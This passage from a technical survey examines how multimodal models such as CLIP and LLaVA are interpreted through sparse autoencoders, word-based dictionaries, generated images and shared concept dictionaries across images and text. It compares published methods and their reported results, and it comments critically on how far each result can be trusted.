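At layer 15, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The autoencoder still accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the activations, and it used about 180 to 215 latents at a time instead of 256. The monosemanticity scores also rose slightly, to 0.518 for images and 0.881 for text, although the new penalties apply only to images. The overlap score is the weakest of these results because it uses the same kind of regions that the latents were trained to match. Comparing the active patches with objects outlined by people would be more convincing.

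The most important question for a unified concept set is whether more latents mean the same thing in both modalities. Liao and colleagues had language models describe what activates each latent in images and in text, then judge whether the two descriptions were consistent. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Layer | Latents that respond to both modalities (ordinary → S2AE) | Share of these with consistent descriptions | Consistent latents as a share of all described |
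|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

With S2AE, the latents that still respond to both modalities are more consistent, which is the gain that Liao and colleagues emphasize. But there are far fewer of them in the middle layers, and at three of the four layers, consistent latents for both modalities make up a smaller share of the dictionary than before. Many latents now respond only to images, and their share at layer 15 rose from 27 to 58 percent. Some of this may be an improvement, if the penalties removed links between unrelated images and words. Still, the regions seem to help describe images more than they help build a shared list of concepts.

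The table also shows that the problem here differs from the one in CLIP. Even with the ordinary autoencoder, most latents responded to both images and text, but only about a third of those latents had consistent descriptions. One S2AE latent, for example, responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text, which should be separate entries in the dictionary.

These judgments depend on the descriptions, and images are harder to describe. When a VLM had to name in one step what a latent's image regions had in common, it often found nothing. For one latent that responded to "Big Ben" in text, it reported no common characteristic. When the VLM instead described each region separately and a language model summarized the descriptions, the summary described a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire. That fits Big Ben, but a strict judge might not count a type of tower and one particular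 tower as the same concept.

### Content without a counterpart

Some latents should serve only one modality because the content they represent exists only in that modality. A photograph of a lawn shows the exact arrangement of thousands of blades of grass, which an ordinary caption doesn't mention. Dhimoïla and colleagues give the example of traces that cropping leaves in an image. An image encoder may represent such details, and a dictionary can't rebuild its activations accurately without entries for them.

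Text also has content that images lack, such as negation. The caption "no dogs on the beach" mentions dogs, but nothing in a photograph of the empty beach distinguishes dogs from anything else that is absent, such as pianos. The words "perhaps", "because" and "next Tuesday" also have no typical appearance. People can draw a calendar or a crossed-out dog, but these are symbols that the viewer has to read.

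This puts two of the requirements for a unified set in conflict. A list whose entries all apply to both modalities can't cover everything, but if it includes entries for only one modality, a researcher has to decide which of them really lack a counterpart. An image-only latent might represent the texture of grass, or it might be half of a concept that the autoencoder has split, and its modality score would be close to 1 either way. The researcher could write detailed descriptions of the texture and check whether any text latent responds to them consistently. But failing to find one wouldn't be conclusive, for the same reason that failing to find a deception latent wouldn't be.

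Other meanings need both the image and the text. Suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded street with the caption "Lovely weather". Neither the photograph nor the caption is sarcastic by itself. If a model gives sarcasm a probability of 0.9 for the complete post, and 0.1 when either part or both are missing, combining them adds 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 beyond what the image and the text each add alone.

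In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that explaining each modality separately misses such effects and can make a model's reasoning seem more thorough than it is. His example is a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One explanation highlights the lungs in the X-ray, and another highlights "cough" in the notes. Both look reasonable, but the model may have ignored the X-ray. Agarwal proposes replacing one input with a neutral one, such as a blank image, and measuring how much the output changes. If replacing the X-ray doesn't change the output, a good explanation shouldn't give the X-ray any role.

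Agarwal also objects that training a separate autoencoder for each modality hides interactions between them. CLIP's encoders process the photograph and the caption separately, so neither embedding can represent the contrast between the flood and "lovely". In a generative VLM, however, a word's activation vector can depend on an earlier image, so a dictionary trained on such vectors could contain a latent for that contrast. Researchers would miss it if they tested images and captions separately, because the latent would activate only when the model received both.

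## Words and generated pictures as a common vocabulary

Some researchers avoid the modality split by using a list of words as the shared concept set instead of learning one from activations. People already understand the words, and CLIP's text encoder maps each one to a vector in the same space as the image embeddings. These word embeddings can therefore serve as a dictionary in which every direction already has a label.

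### A photograph as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, built such a dictionary from the captions of LAION-400m, a collection of images and text from the internet. They took the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after removing near duplicates and offensive material. For each image, SpLiCE then solves

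minimize ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, subject to w ≥ 0

where z is the image embedding, the columns of C are the word embeddings, and w lists the weight of each word. This resembles the loss of a sparse autoencoder, but C stays fixed and only w changes, so there is nothing to train. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts this with a related method, DN-CBM, that learns its dictionary.

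Bhalla and colleagues don't allow negative weights because few concepts have a clear opposite. A negative amount of "tiger", for example, doesn't mean anything. CLIP doesn't represent negation this way either. In their vocabulary, a word's embedding has an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the embedding of the same word after "not".

Because of the modality gap, adding up word embeddings with positive weights doesn't produce a vector in the region where images lie. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract each modality's average, rescale the results to length 1, and add the image average back at the end. When they decomposed the image average, they got words such as "flickr" and "posed", which suggests that the correction mostly removes the information that the input is a photograph.

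They tested the reconstructions on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP gives an image the label whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The reconstructions in this table used 20 to 35 words per image.

| Data set | Accuracy with CLIP's embeddings | Accuracy with SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

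With 512 words per image, SpLiCE matched CLIP's accuracy on the three data sets tested. But CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions, so a sum of 512 words is no shorter than the embedding it explains.

The reconstructions kept most of the accuracy even though they were not close to the original embeddings. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of reconstructions from 15,000 random directions. For example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "dog", with the embedding (1, 0, 0), and "grass", with (0, 1, 0), and a photograph has the embedding (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). With λ = 0.06, the best weights are 0.42 for "dog" and 0.30 for "grass". The cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the photograph is only 0.6, but "dog" is the closest label to both.

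Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly meaningless "noise", such as lighting and camera orientation. Their own examples make this less clear, since SpLiCE described one photograph as a "macro shot" and another as black and white. When they used more than 30 entries per image to find the image that matches a caption, a dictionary learned from images did slightly better than the words. So the words probably miss some information useful for matching.

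Sometimes the missing information is just a name. ImageNet has many classes for animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy significantly. For the curly-coated retriever, SpLiCE combined "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which is a good description, but a reader who saw only those words might think of three dogs or a crossbreed. As with TCAV and Network Dissection, someone has to supply the right concept first.

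A word may also not have its usual meaning when it describes an image. For ImageNet's photographs of kimonos, SpLiCE gave "doll" as one of the top seven concepts, although all the photographs showed real people. CLIP may associate kimonos with dolls because of its training data, in which case SpLiCE has revealed something about the model. Or "doll" may be the nearest available word for some other property.

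Removing words from the sum gives better evidence than reading them. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for glasses and eyewear to zero in photographs of celebrities, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 69 percent, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97 to 96 percent. The words therefore carry fairly specific information about glasses. But this experiment changes the reconstructed embedding after CLIP has finished processing the image, so it doesn't show how the image encoder computed that information.

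### Words for parts of the image encoder

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used text to describe the parts of CLIP's image encoder that produce the embedding. They studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer, where each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel and add their own outputs. The image embedding is then a sum of direct contributions from heads and MLPs, each a vector in the space that images share with text.

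Most of these direct contributions matter little. Replacing all the MLPs' contributions with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The last four attention layers had most of the direct effect, so Gandelsman and colleagues focused on the heads in those layers.

Their algorithm, TEXTSPAN, starts with a pool of image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it finds the description whose dot product with the head's output varies most across images. If the dot products for "red" are 5, 1, 5 and 1 on four images, and those for "a photograph" are always 3, TEXTSPAN picks "red", because "a photograph" doesn't distinguish the images. It then removes the chosen description's direction from the head's outputs and the other descriptions, and repeats the search.

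Some heads have very consistent descriptions. The top three for one head are all shapes (a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval), and other heads specialize in colors, textures or places. The researchers also used the descriptions to correct a classifier. In the Waterbirds data set, most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, so a classifier can rely on the background. Removing the heads associated with the background raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 48 to 73 percent.

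This supports the descriptions of those heads, but TEXTSPAN always returns the best description in the pool, even if none fits well, so the pool must be diverse enough to cover what each head does. A short label can also hide the fact that a head has more than one function. The top five descriptions for the "counting" head include images with six subjects and images of the number 10. The head may represent quantity in general, or it may both count objects and read numerals. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automates this labelling by giving ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads as examples. This saves time but adds another step at which a head with several functions can be given a single label.

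TEXTSPAN also doesn't measure indirect effects. An MLP that adds little directly to the final embedding may still supply information that a later head uses.

### Learned entries with pictures and words

Researchers can also learn the directions first and use language only to describe them. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, did this inside a generative VLM. Their main model, DePALM, connects CLIP's image encoder to OPT-6.7B, a language model with 32 layers, and writes captions for photographs. The captioning training changed only the connection between the image encoder and the language model.

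They build a separate dictionary for each word, such as "dog". They collect images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain the word, and record the residual stream in a late layer just before the model writes "dog". They then approximate the matrix of recorded vectors, Z, as the product UV. The columns of U are 20 directions, and V contains the activation of each direction on each image. The activations can't be negative, and a penalty keeps most of them small.

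Each direction is described by the five images that activate it most and by a list of words. The words come from multiplying the direction by the matrix used to score the next token, as Liu and Deng did for latents. For "dog", the directions include ones for black dogs, brown dogs, long-haired dogs, puppies, dogs playing or running, and dogs with cats. Another is for hot dogs, whose name contains the same word.

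On new photographs of dogs, the words for the most active direction had an average CLIPScore of 0.61, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for human captions. So the words usually fit the picture, though much less well than a caption. For "bus", a simpler method that used the recorded vectors with the largest norms as the dictionary scored higher (0.67 against 0.63). But its entries mostly shared the same words, so they were less useful for distinguishing kinds of bus pictures.

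In early layers, the decoded words match the images no better than random words do. The scores rise noticeably only late in the model, between layers 20 and 25. The decoding step may partly explain this, because the matrix that scores tokens normally receives the output of the last layer. An earlier layer could represent long-haired dogs in a form that this matrix can't convert into matching words.

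Parekh and colleagues call these entries multimodal concepts, but their main experiments support a narrower claim. All the vectors come from captions of photographs, so the experiments don't test whether the "long hair" direction is also active when someone types a sentence about a long-haired dog. Each word also has its own dictionary of 20 entries, so a researcher still has to decide which words to investigate.

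### Drawing an activation

Newer models can both write text and generate images, which makes it possible to describe an activation with a picture. Suppose such a model correctly answers "Africa" to the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" It probably had to represent an elephant to reach this answer, but the answer doesn't mention one. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) use the model's own image generator to look for a representation of the elephant in its activations.

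Their method, the V-LENS, takes the activation vector h at the word "animal" in some layer ℓ. It then inserts an adjusted version of this vector into a separate request, "a photo of a thing", in place of the vector for "thing". The adjustment is

v = m + s × Dx / ‖Dx‖, where x = h − a

Here a is the average activation vector in layer ℓ, and m is the average in the layer where the vector goes. D rescales each coordinate to match its usual spread in that layer, and s sets the usual distance from the average. All these numbers come from ordinary text, so the method needs no training on pictures. The model then draws an image as usual.

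Braun and colleagues tested whether the pictures depend on context. In one test, a sentence used the same word with two meanings, such as a furry bat and a baseball bat, and each picture had to show the right one. In a harder test, two questions described different objects without naming them, and both descriptions ended with the same word. For example, "tusks" should produce a picture of an elephant after one description and a walrus after the other. Three VLMs judged the pictures.

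| Model | Both meanings drawn (of 20 words) | Both unnamed objects drawn (of 30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 12.5 | 2 |
| Show-o2 | 15 | 8 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 15 | 4 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 15 | 6 |

The half point is there because each word appeared in two sentences, once with its meanings in each order. Assigning the correct labels at random within each pair or word would give about half of the maximum for each score. All four models were clearly above chance on words with two meanings, but only Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 were significantly above chance on unnamed objects.

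On 16 questions like the one about the elephant, the pictures showed the unnamed object for at least two thirds of the questions that a model answered correctly. On a larger set of new questions, with stricter choices for the judges, the average over three models was 33 percent. Inserting the plain word without its context gave 3 percent, so the activations clearly help, but the method misses most objects.

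Generated pictures and words also reveal different things. Methods that translate the same activations into likely words rarely found the object at the last word of the description. But at later positions in HunyuanImage-3.0, one such method found it for 8 of 12 questions, while the pictures showed it for only 1.

### Does the model use what the picture shows?

A picture of an elephant doesn't prove that the model used "elephant" to answer "Africa". Braun and colleagues investigated the connection between pictures and answers by training small additions to the models to make the pictures correct. For a text such as "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", they trained the additions so that the activation at "it" produced a picture of the sandwich.

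This training raised the share of pairs with correct pictures on new texts from 2 to 86 percent in BAGEL. It didn't improve the model's answers, as BAGEL named the right object in 78 percent of cases before the training and in 74 percent after it. The model could often identify what "it" referred to even when the V-LENS showed nothing useful. The picture can therefore differ from the information that the model uses.

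A second experiment found a closer connection. The models read stories about objects that might change, such as white bread in a toaster, and answered questions about the result. Training with pictures of the right outcome raised Show-o2's accuracy from 36 to 50 percent. After training with pictures of the wrong outcome, its accuracy was 35 percent. In HunyuanImage-3.0, however, accuracy rose from 40 to 51 percent with the right pictures and to 48 percent with the wrong ones, so most of that gain can't come from what the pictures showed. Both models were tested on the same stories used in training.

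With a second set of 56 stories, Braun and colleagues copied the trained activations for the object into the original Show-o2, and its correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49. This shows that the activations affect the answer, but the copying replaces them entirely, including any information that doesn't appear in the picture. A more direct test would change only the part of an activation that produces the elephant and check whether the answer changes to another continent.

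The method works for objects, colors and visible conditions, but Braun and colleagues don't claim that it reliably shows numbers, relations or abstract ideas. Text-only content, such as "perhaps" and "because", would be especially hard to draw. An image generator also has to fill the whole frame. If it draws an elephant on dry grass, the grass may come from the activation or from the generator's tendency to put elephants there. The judges were told to ignore such background objects, so their scores don't measure how much the generator adds.

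### Free descriptions

Free text can express more than a picture or a list of words. SpLiCE would give "dog", "man" and "chase" the same weights whether the dog chases the man or the man chases the dog, but a sentence can distinguish the two. Language models can describe activations in such sentences, and researchers can train them to do it better.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a latent's decoder direction into a language model and train its later layers to write an explanation. The model is not given any texts that activate the latent. With the largest of three Gemma 3 models, the explanations agreed with existing ones for up to 52 percent of new latents in the main test set. In a late layer of the smallest model, they agreed for about 5 percent.

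Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with an existing explanation doesn't establish that a new one is correct, because the existing explanations were themselves guesses from examples. They trained and tested only on latents whose existing explanations had passed a quality check, so their model may write an equally clear explanation for a latent that has no clear meaning. Braun and colleagues cite related work by Gong and colleagues in which a model's description of an activation reflected what the model would tend to write anyway more than it reflected the activation.

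Natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, add a check on the description. According to Braun and colleagues, they learn to reconstruct activations through text, so the text takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's latents. If the text leaves out the elephant, the reconstruction should be worse. This is an advantage over a description that nobody compares with the activation.

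Reconstruction is probably better at catching omissions than additions, though. If descriptions often include a false detail, the part of the system that rebuilds the activation can learn to ignore it, and the error stays low. The two parts could also come to use some phrases in a way people wouldn't understand, a concern Choi and colleagues raised about their trained predictor. A low error would then show that the text carries the information, but not that a person reading it would learn what the activation represents.

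## Learning one dictionary for both modalities

A learned dictionary takes its directions from the model's activations rather than from an outside vocabulary of words or generated pictures, but it can compare images with text only if its entries mean the same thing for both. Separate autoencoders for images and text don't meet this condition, because latent 7 in one has no connection to latent 7 in the other, a problem that Shen and colleagues call concept mismatch. Swapping latents 7 and 12 in one autoencoder, along with their encoder rows and decoder columns, leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so nothing in training pushes a concept such as "beach" toward the same number in both.

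With a single dictionary, a researcher can check directly whether a picture and its description activate the same latents. Shen and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA described a kitchen with ovens and stoves but added a microwave and a refrigerator that weren't there. The image activated latents for ovens and stoves, while the text activated latents for microwaves and refrigerators. They conclude that information about the objects didn't pass properly from the image to the text. That is plausible, but they average the text's activations over its tokens. If those tokens include words the model has already written, the refrigerator latent may only reflect the word "refrigerator" in the description.

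### Building shared concepts into a model

An early way to avoid concept mismatch was to train the shared concepts into the model from the start. Dominici, Magister and colleagues (2023), in *SHARCS*, use a separate encoder for each modality to turn an input into a list of concepts with values between 0 and 1. A second encoder for each modality maps this list into a shared space, and a final network uses the shared values to solve a task. For two modalities, the loss is

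loss = task loss + λ‖s₁ − s₂‖

where s₁ and s₂ are the shared values for the same example in each modality. If a picture of a red ball gives (0.9, 0.1) and its caption gives (0.6, 0.5), the distance between them is 0.5. The encoders could reduce every distance to zero by giving all inputs the same values, but then the final network couldn't solve the task.

The tasks were small. In one, the network adds a digit given as an image to one given as a graph. In another, it determines whether a caption fits a simple scene. SHARCS did better than networks that received only one modality, and generally at least as well as other networks that received both. It also works when an input is missing. If there is no caption, for example, it substitutes the training caption whose shared concepts are closest to those of the picture.

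However, this only explains networks trained this way. To find out what CLIP or LLaVA represents, a researcher has to leave the model unchanged and learn the concepts after training.

### VL-SAE

VL-SAE learns one set of latents from the activations of a trained model. For CLIP-type models, Shen and colleagues use the final embeddings. For LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL, they take a late layer of the language model and average the image tokens into one vector and the text tokens into another. Averaging makes images and text easy to compare, but an object that fills only a few of the hundreds of image patches has little influence on the average.

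For generative models, Shen and colleagues first train an auxiliary autoencoder, with a linear encoder and a linear decoder for each modality. This step is needed because LLaVA's training, for example, never compares an image vector with a text vector, so the cosine similarity between them may be a poor measure of how similar their meanings are. A contrastive loss like CLIP's aligns the encoded vectors of matching images and texts, and a reconstruction loss trains the autoencoder to recover the original vectors. The sparse autoencoder then takes the encoded vectors as input.

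Images and text pass through different linear maps, so a shared latent generally corresponds to one direction in LLaVA's activation space for images and another for text. The auxiliary autoencoder learns to match the two directions. A shared "beach" latent may therefore show that image and text activations both contain information about beaches, but not that LLaVA itself treats it as the same information.

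Next comes the sparse encoder. For an input x and a latent's weights w, it computes

g(x, w) = ‖x/‖x‖ − w/‖w‖‖ = √(2 − 2cos(x, w))

activation = 2 − g(x, w)

An input that points in the same direction as the weights gives an activation of 2, a perpendicular input gives about 0.59, and an opposite one gives 0. Top-K then keeps the 256 largest activations in most of the experiments. The dictionary for LLaVA has 32,768 latents.

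Shen and colleagues chose a distance because it satisfies the triangle inequality. For an image v and a text t,

|g(v, w) − g(t, w)| ≤ g(v, t)

so before Top-K, a latent's activations for the two can't differ by more than the distance between them. If the image and text have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the limit is √0.2, or about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 2. A latent with an activation of 1 for the image must then have at least 0.55 for the text. That constrains it somewhat, although even a latent perpendicular to the text would have 0.59. If the cosine is 0.3, the limit is √1.4, or about 1.18, and the activation could fall from 1 all the way to 0. Because of the modality gap, photographs and their captions in CLIP-type models are usually closer to the second case, where the bound guarantees almost nothing.

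An encoder that uses cosine similarity directly has the same limit. If v, t and w all have length 1, the difference between cos(v, w) and cos(t, w) is the dot product of v − t with w, which can't exceed the length of v − t. The two encoders also rank latents in the same order, since the distance falls whenever the cosine rises, so Top-K would pick the same latents with the same weights.

The size of the activations does change. Cosines of 0.5 and 0.1 differ by a factor of five, but the corresponding activations are 1 and 0.66. The decoder therefore receives more even inputs, so training can arrive at different weights. Using the distance does help in practice, but probably not because of the triangle inequality.

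Finally, VL-SAE has a separate decoder for each modality. In the earlier example, a photograph of a baseball had the activation vector (3, 1) and its caption had (−3, 1). A single decoder can rebuild both only if the latents encode whether the input is an image or text. With two decoders, the image decoder can always add 3 to the first coordinate and the text decoder can always subtract 3, so one baseball latent is enough for both.

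The drawback is that each latent now has two decoder directions. The sparse autoencoder's loss contains only reconstruction errors, so no term encourages a latent to have the same meaning in both modalities. Any agreement has to come from the encoder, which gives nearby images and texts similar activations.

### Judging the concepts

To check whether the latents are consistent, Shen and colleagues collected the images and texts that most activate each one. They embedded these with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a public CLIP model, and averaged the image and text embeddings separately. Similarity within a latent is the cosine between its two averages, which should be high. Similarity between latents compares one latent's images with another's texts, and should be low. The table shows the results for a dictionary of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 itself.

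| Autoencoder | Similarity within a latent | Similarity between latents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.189 | 0.169 |
| Cosine encoder | 0.189 | 0.152 |
| Distance encoder | 0.202 | 0.136 |
| Distance encoder and separate decoders (VL-SAE) | 0.213 | 0.115 |

The most informative number is the difference between the columns. It is only 0.02 with the standard autoencoder, so a latent's texts fit its images barely better than another latent's texts do. With VL-SAE it is about 0.10. On LLaVA 1.5, the difference grew from 0.02 to 0.04, but fell to 0.005 without the auxiliary autoencoder.

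These scores are partly circular, because the same model is used to produce the embeddings and to score the result. The dictionary groups images and texts that are close to the same weights in OpenCLIP's space, and OpenCLIP then rates them as similar. If OpenCLIP fails to distinguish two concepts, a latent that mixes them can still score well. LLaVA is a different model, but it uses CLIP's image encoder, so it may have some of the same errors as OpenCLIP. Shen and colleagues also warn that CLIP similarity can be nearly the same for matching and non-matching image-text pairs.

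Human judgments are more convincing. Ten participants repeatedly chose the best of three concepts, one from VL-SAE, one from a standard autoencoder shared by both modalities, and one from a pair of separate autoencoders. For OpenCLIP, they chose VL-SAE's concept 65.9 percent of the time, the shared autoencoder's 33.5 percent, and the separate autoencoders' 0.6 percent. The results for LLaVA were similar. This is good evidence that VL-SAE improves on a standard shared autoencoder, but it doesn't show that participants thought any of the concepts were good.

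Some latents are active on almost every input and are hard to interpret. For example, a latent that responded most strongly to text about a hard rock artist also ranked among the top latents for a photograph of a kitchen. Shen and colleagues divide each activation by the latent's average before explaining an input, which lowers the rank of such latents but leaves them in the dictionary.

They also tried to use the dictionary to improve the models. For zero-shot classification, they added the similarity between the latents of an image and a label to the usual similarity between their embeddings. Average accuracy over 14 data sets rose by 0.6 to 0.9 points across four sizes of OpenCLIP. But for each data set, they chose the weight of the new term that performed best. With one fixed weight, the gains on the two largest models were only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

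The effect on hallucinations was larger. Shen and colleagues added most of the image's latent activations to those of the text, decoded the result into the language model's activations, and combined the predictions the model made with and without this change. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points for LLaVA 1.5 and 1 to 4 points for Qwen-VL. In LLaVA's longer descriptions, the share that mentioned an absent object fell from 53.4 to 47.8 percent.

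These gains suggest that the image activations contain information the model doesn't fully use when it writes. It is less clear that transferring this information requires a dictionary of concepts. Sending it through the auxiliary autoencoder alone would be a useful control.

### A penalty for using different latents

VL-SAE relies on its architecture to make images and text share latents, while Kaushik and colleagues, who blame the modality split partly on training for reconstruction alone, put the requirement in the loss. For the latent activations z of an image and w of its matching text, they add the group-sparse loss

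L = λ Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

to the two reconstruction errors. Suppose the image activates one latent at 3 and the text activates one at 4. If it is the same latent, the sum is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If they are two different latents, the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. The penalty thus makes it cheaper for a matching pair to share latents.

Images and text share the same encoder and decoder weights, and only an offset differs. Each latent therefore has one decoder direction, unlike in VL-SAE. In the full version of the method, Kaushik and colleagues also hide a random share of the latents (20 percent for CLIP) before Top-K selection during training. They hide the same latents for an image and its text, so Top-K selects from the same remaining latents for both.

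They tested the result by using the latents instead of the embeddings for zero-shot classification. A completely split dictionary would make this impossible, because every image-text similarity would be zero.

| Compared for CLIP | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| Top-K latents | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| With the group-sparse loss | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
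| With the loss and masking | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |

The penalty makes image and text latents much more comparable, but on ImageNet they still give little more than half of CLIP's accuracy, partly because each input can use only 32 latents. In another set of runs, doubling this limit to 64 raised ImageNet accuracy from 36.1 to 39.9 percent. The benefit also depends on the model. For SigLIP2, the full method raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.1 to 48.1 percent but slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

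In the SigLIP2 dictionary, the number of latents active for both modalities rose from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288, and the number of dead ones fell from 5,258 to 1,875. A latent counts as active for both if at least one image and at least one text activate it, even if the two are unrelated. This is a much looser test than the modality score of Papadimitriou and colleagues, which compares average activations. Kaushik and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning the images and texts that activate each latent are. They used a different CLIP model from the one the dictionary describes, which is somewhat fairer than using the same one. Far more latents scored well with the new loss than without it.

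Kaushik and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a linear classifier they trained to detect blonde hair from CLIP embeddings of celebrities' photographs. They named each latent after the word or phrase with the closest embedding, then found the latents that contributed most to the answer "blonde". With the ordinary dictionary, the top seven names included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With the new one, most were phrases such as "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which also suggest that the classifier relies partly on gender. The "cactus" latent may respond to sensible pictures and still get the wrong name, because an image-only direction can be far from the embedding of the right word.

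They also trained dictionaries for a model that compares music with text. Starting from the request "A peaceful song", they raised the activation of a latent named "violin" and searched for the closest recording. The best match changed from music without a violin to music with one in the background, then to music with the violin as the main instrument. Changing a latent in the text therefore changed which recording was chosen in the intended way, although this is a single example.

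### Equal energy in both modalities

Since reconstruction alone can't determine which dictionary is right, Dhimoïla and colleagues propose a further criterion, the Iso-Energy Assumption. They define a latent's energy as its average squared activation, and assume that a concept shared by both modalities has equal energy in each:

average of zₖ² over images = average of zₖ² over texts

If latent k responds to baseballs with an activation of 2 on 1 percent of photographs and 1 percent of captions, its energy is 0.04 in both. The assumption is that a concept shared by images and text should activate its latent similarly in both.

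This can fail in both directions. Many photographs show grass that nobody mentions in the caption, so a grass latent could have more energy for images even if it means the same thing in both modalities. A latent that responds to photographs of buses and to the word "Tuesday" could have exactly equal energy. The penalty that Dhimoïla and colleagues use in training is stricter than the assumption, because it compares matching pairs:

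L = −β × average of cos(z, w)

where z and w are again the latent activations of an image and its text. If every pair had identical activations, each latent's energy would also be equal across the modalities, but equal energy doesn't require the pairs to match.

On CLIP, the penalty had almost no effect when β was below 0.0001, and when β was above 0.001 the autoencoder learned latents that are active on every input. Such a latent can lower the penalty without adding any information about the image or the text. For example, if an image and its text have latent vectors of length 1 with nothing in common, their cosine is 0. Adding one latent with an activation of 3 to both raises the cosine to 9/10. The same change would increase the group-sparse loss, because any extra activation increases that loss.

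Dhimoïla and colleagues added the penalty to a matching-pursuit autoencoder and tested it on six models. The table shows the share of variation that the dictionary explains, and the image-text alignment due to latents for both modalities divided by the alignment due to latents for only one. Each cell gives the value without the penalty, then with it.

| Model | Variation explained | Alignment ratio |
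|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859 → 0.837 | 0.33 → 4.23 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793 → 0.787 | 1.57 → 4.09 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.754 → 0.742 | 4.07 → 16.02 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.755 → 0.747 | 8.74 → 16.58 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 → 0.784 | 1.37 → 2.18 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884 → 0.885 | 0.71 → 1.48 |

The penalty slightly worsened reconstruction in five of the six models, while the ratio rose in all six. The ratio rose more than tenfold in CLIP ViT-B/32 and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the other five, although Dhimoïla and colleagues describe the increase as more than tenfold across models.

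Without the penalty, most of the alignment in CLIP ViT-B/32 and SigLIP2 comes from latents for a single modality, much as Papadimitriou and colleagues describe with their bridges. Adding the penalty makes shared latents the main source. The dictionaries with and without the penalty reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well, so one dictionary isn't enough to determine how the model connects images with text.

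Other choices affect the ratio too. With a CLIP dictionary eight times larger and 50 active latents instead of 20, the ratio was 1.13 without the penalty and 2.69 with it. An autoencoder that applies Top-K across a whole batch reached 2.71 at that size without the penalty.

The shared latents do have practical uses. Suppose someone wants to find a picture of a sapphire by combining a photograph of a ruby with the text "is not red but blue". Adding the text's embedding to the photograph's gives a vector unlike that of any real image, because it also adds whatever marks the input as text. Dhimoïla and colleagues instead add only the part of the text's embedding that comes from the shared latents. For all six models, the resulting vectors were closer to real image embeddings, and they worked about as well as the plain sums for finding clothes from a photograph and a requested change.

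### Connecting two frozen models

A shared dictionary can also be part of a new multimodal system. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from VL-SAE's, connects the image encoder DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna-7B without changing either. One sparse encoder processes the original image features, a version of them adapted to language, and text. Each of the three has its own decoder. Instead of Top-K, the encoder uses soft gates that reduce weak activations without setting them exactly to zero.

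Sharing an encoder doesn't guarantee that images and text correspond, so the method adds two kinds of alignment loss. One works on whole examples and pulls an adapted image towards its own caption, as in CLIP. The other works on single latents. It rewards a high correlation between how strongly a latent responds to the images in a set of matching pairs and how strongly it responds to the captions. If a latent responds to the first and third images, it should also respond to the first and third captions. It should not follow the responses of other latents. This directly guards against a latent that responds to pictures of buses and to the word "Tuesday", unless the two usually appear together.

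SAVERA wrote better captions than seven other ways of connecting the same two models. On CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match ones people wrote, it scored 0.562, while the best alternative scored 0.511. Without the shared sparse encoder, the score fell to 0.538, and the share of captions that mention an object not in the image rose from 9.1 to 12.2 percent. The encoder therefore improves the captions, but these tests don't measure whether people can understand the latents or would give them the same meaning for images and text.

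Adapting the image features to language also made some visual information harder to recover. On a test of spatial relations, the original features scored 76.1 percent and the adapted ones 65.5 percent. On object recognition, they scored 66.6 and 59.8 percent. SAVERA therefore combines both versions before passing them to the language model. Without the original features in this step, the CIDEr score fell to 0.540 and more captions mentioned objects that weren't there.

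## Learning two dictionaries and matching them

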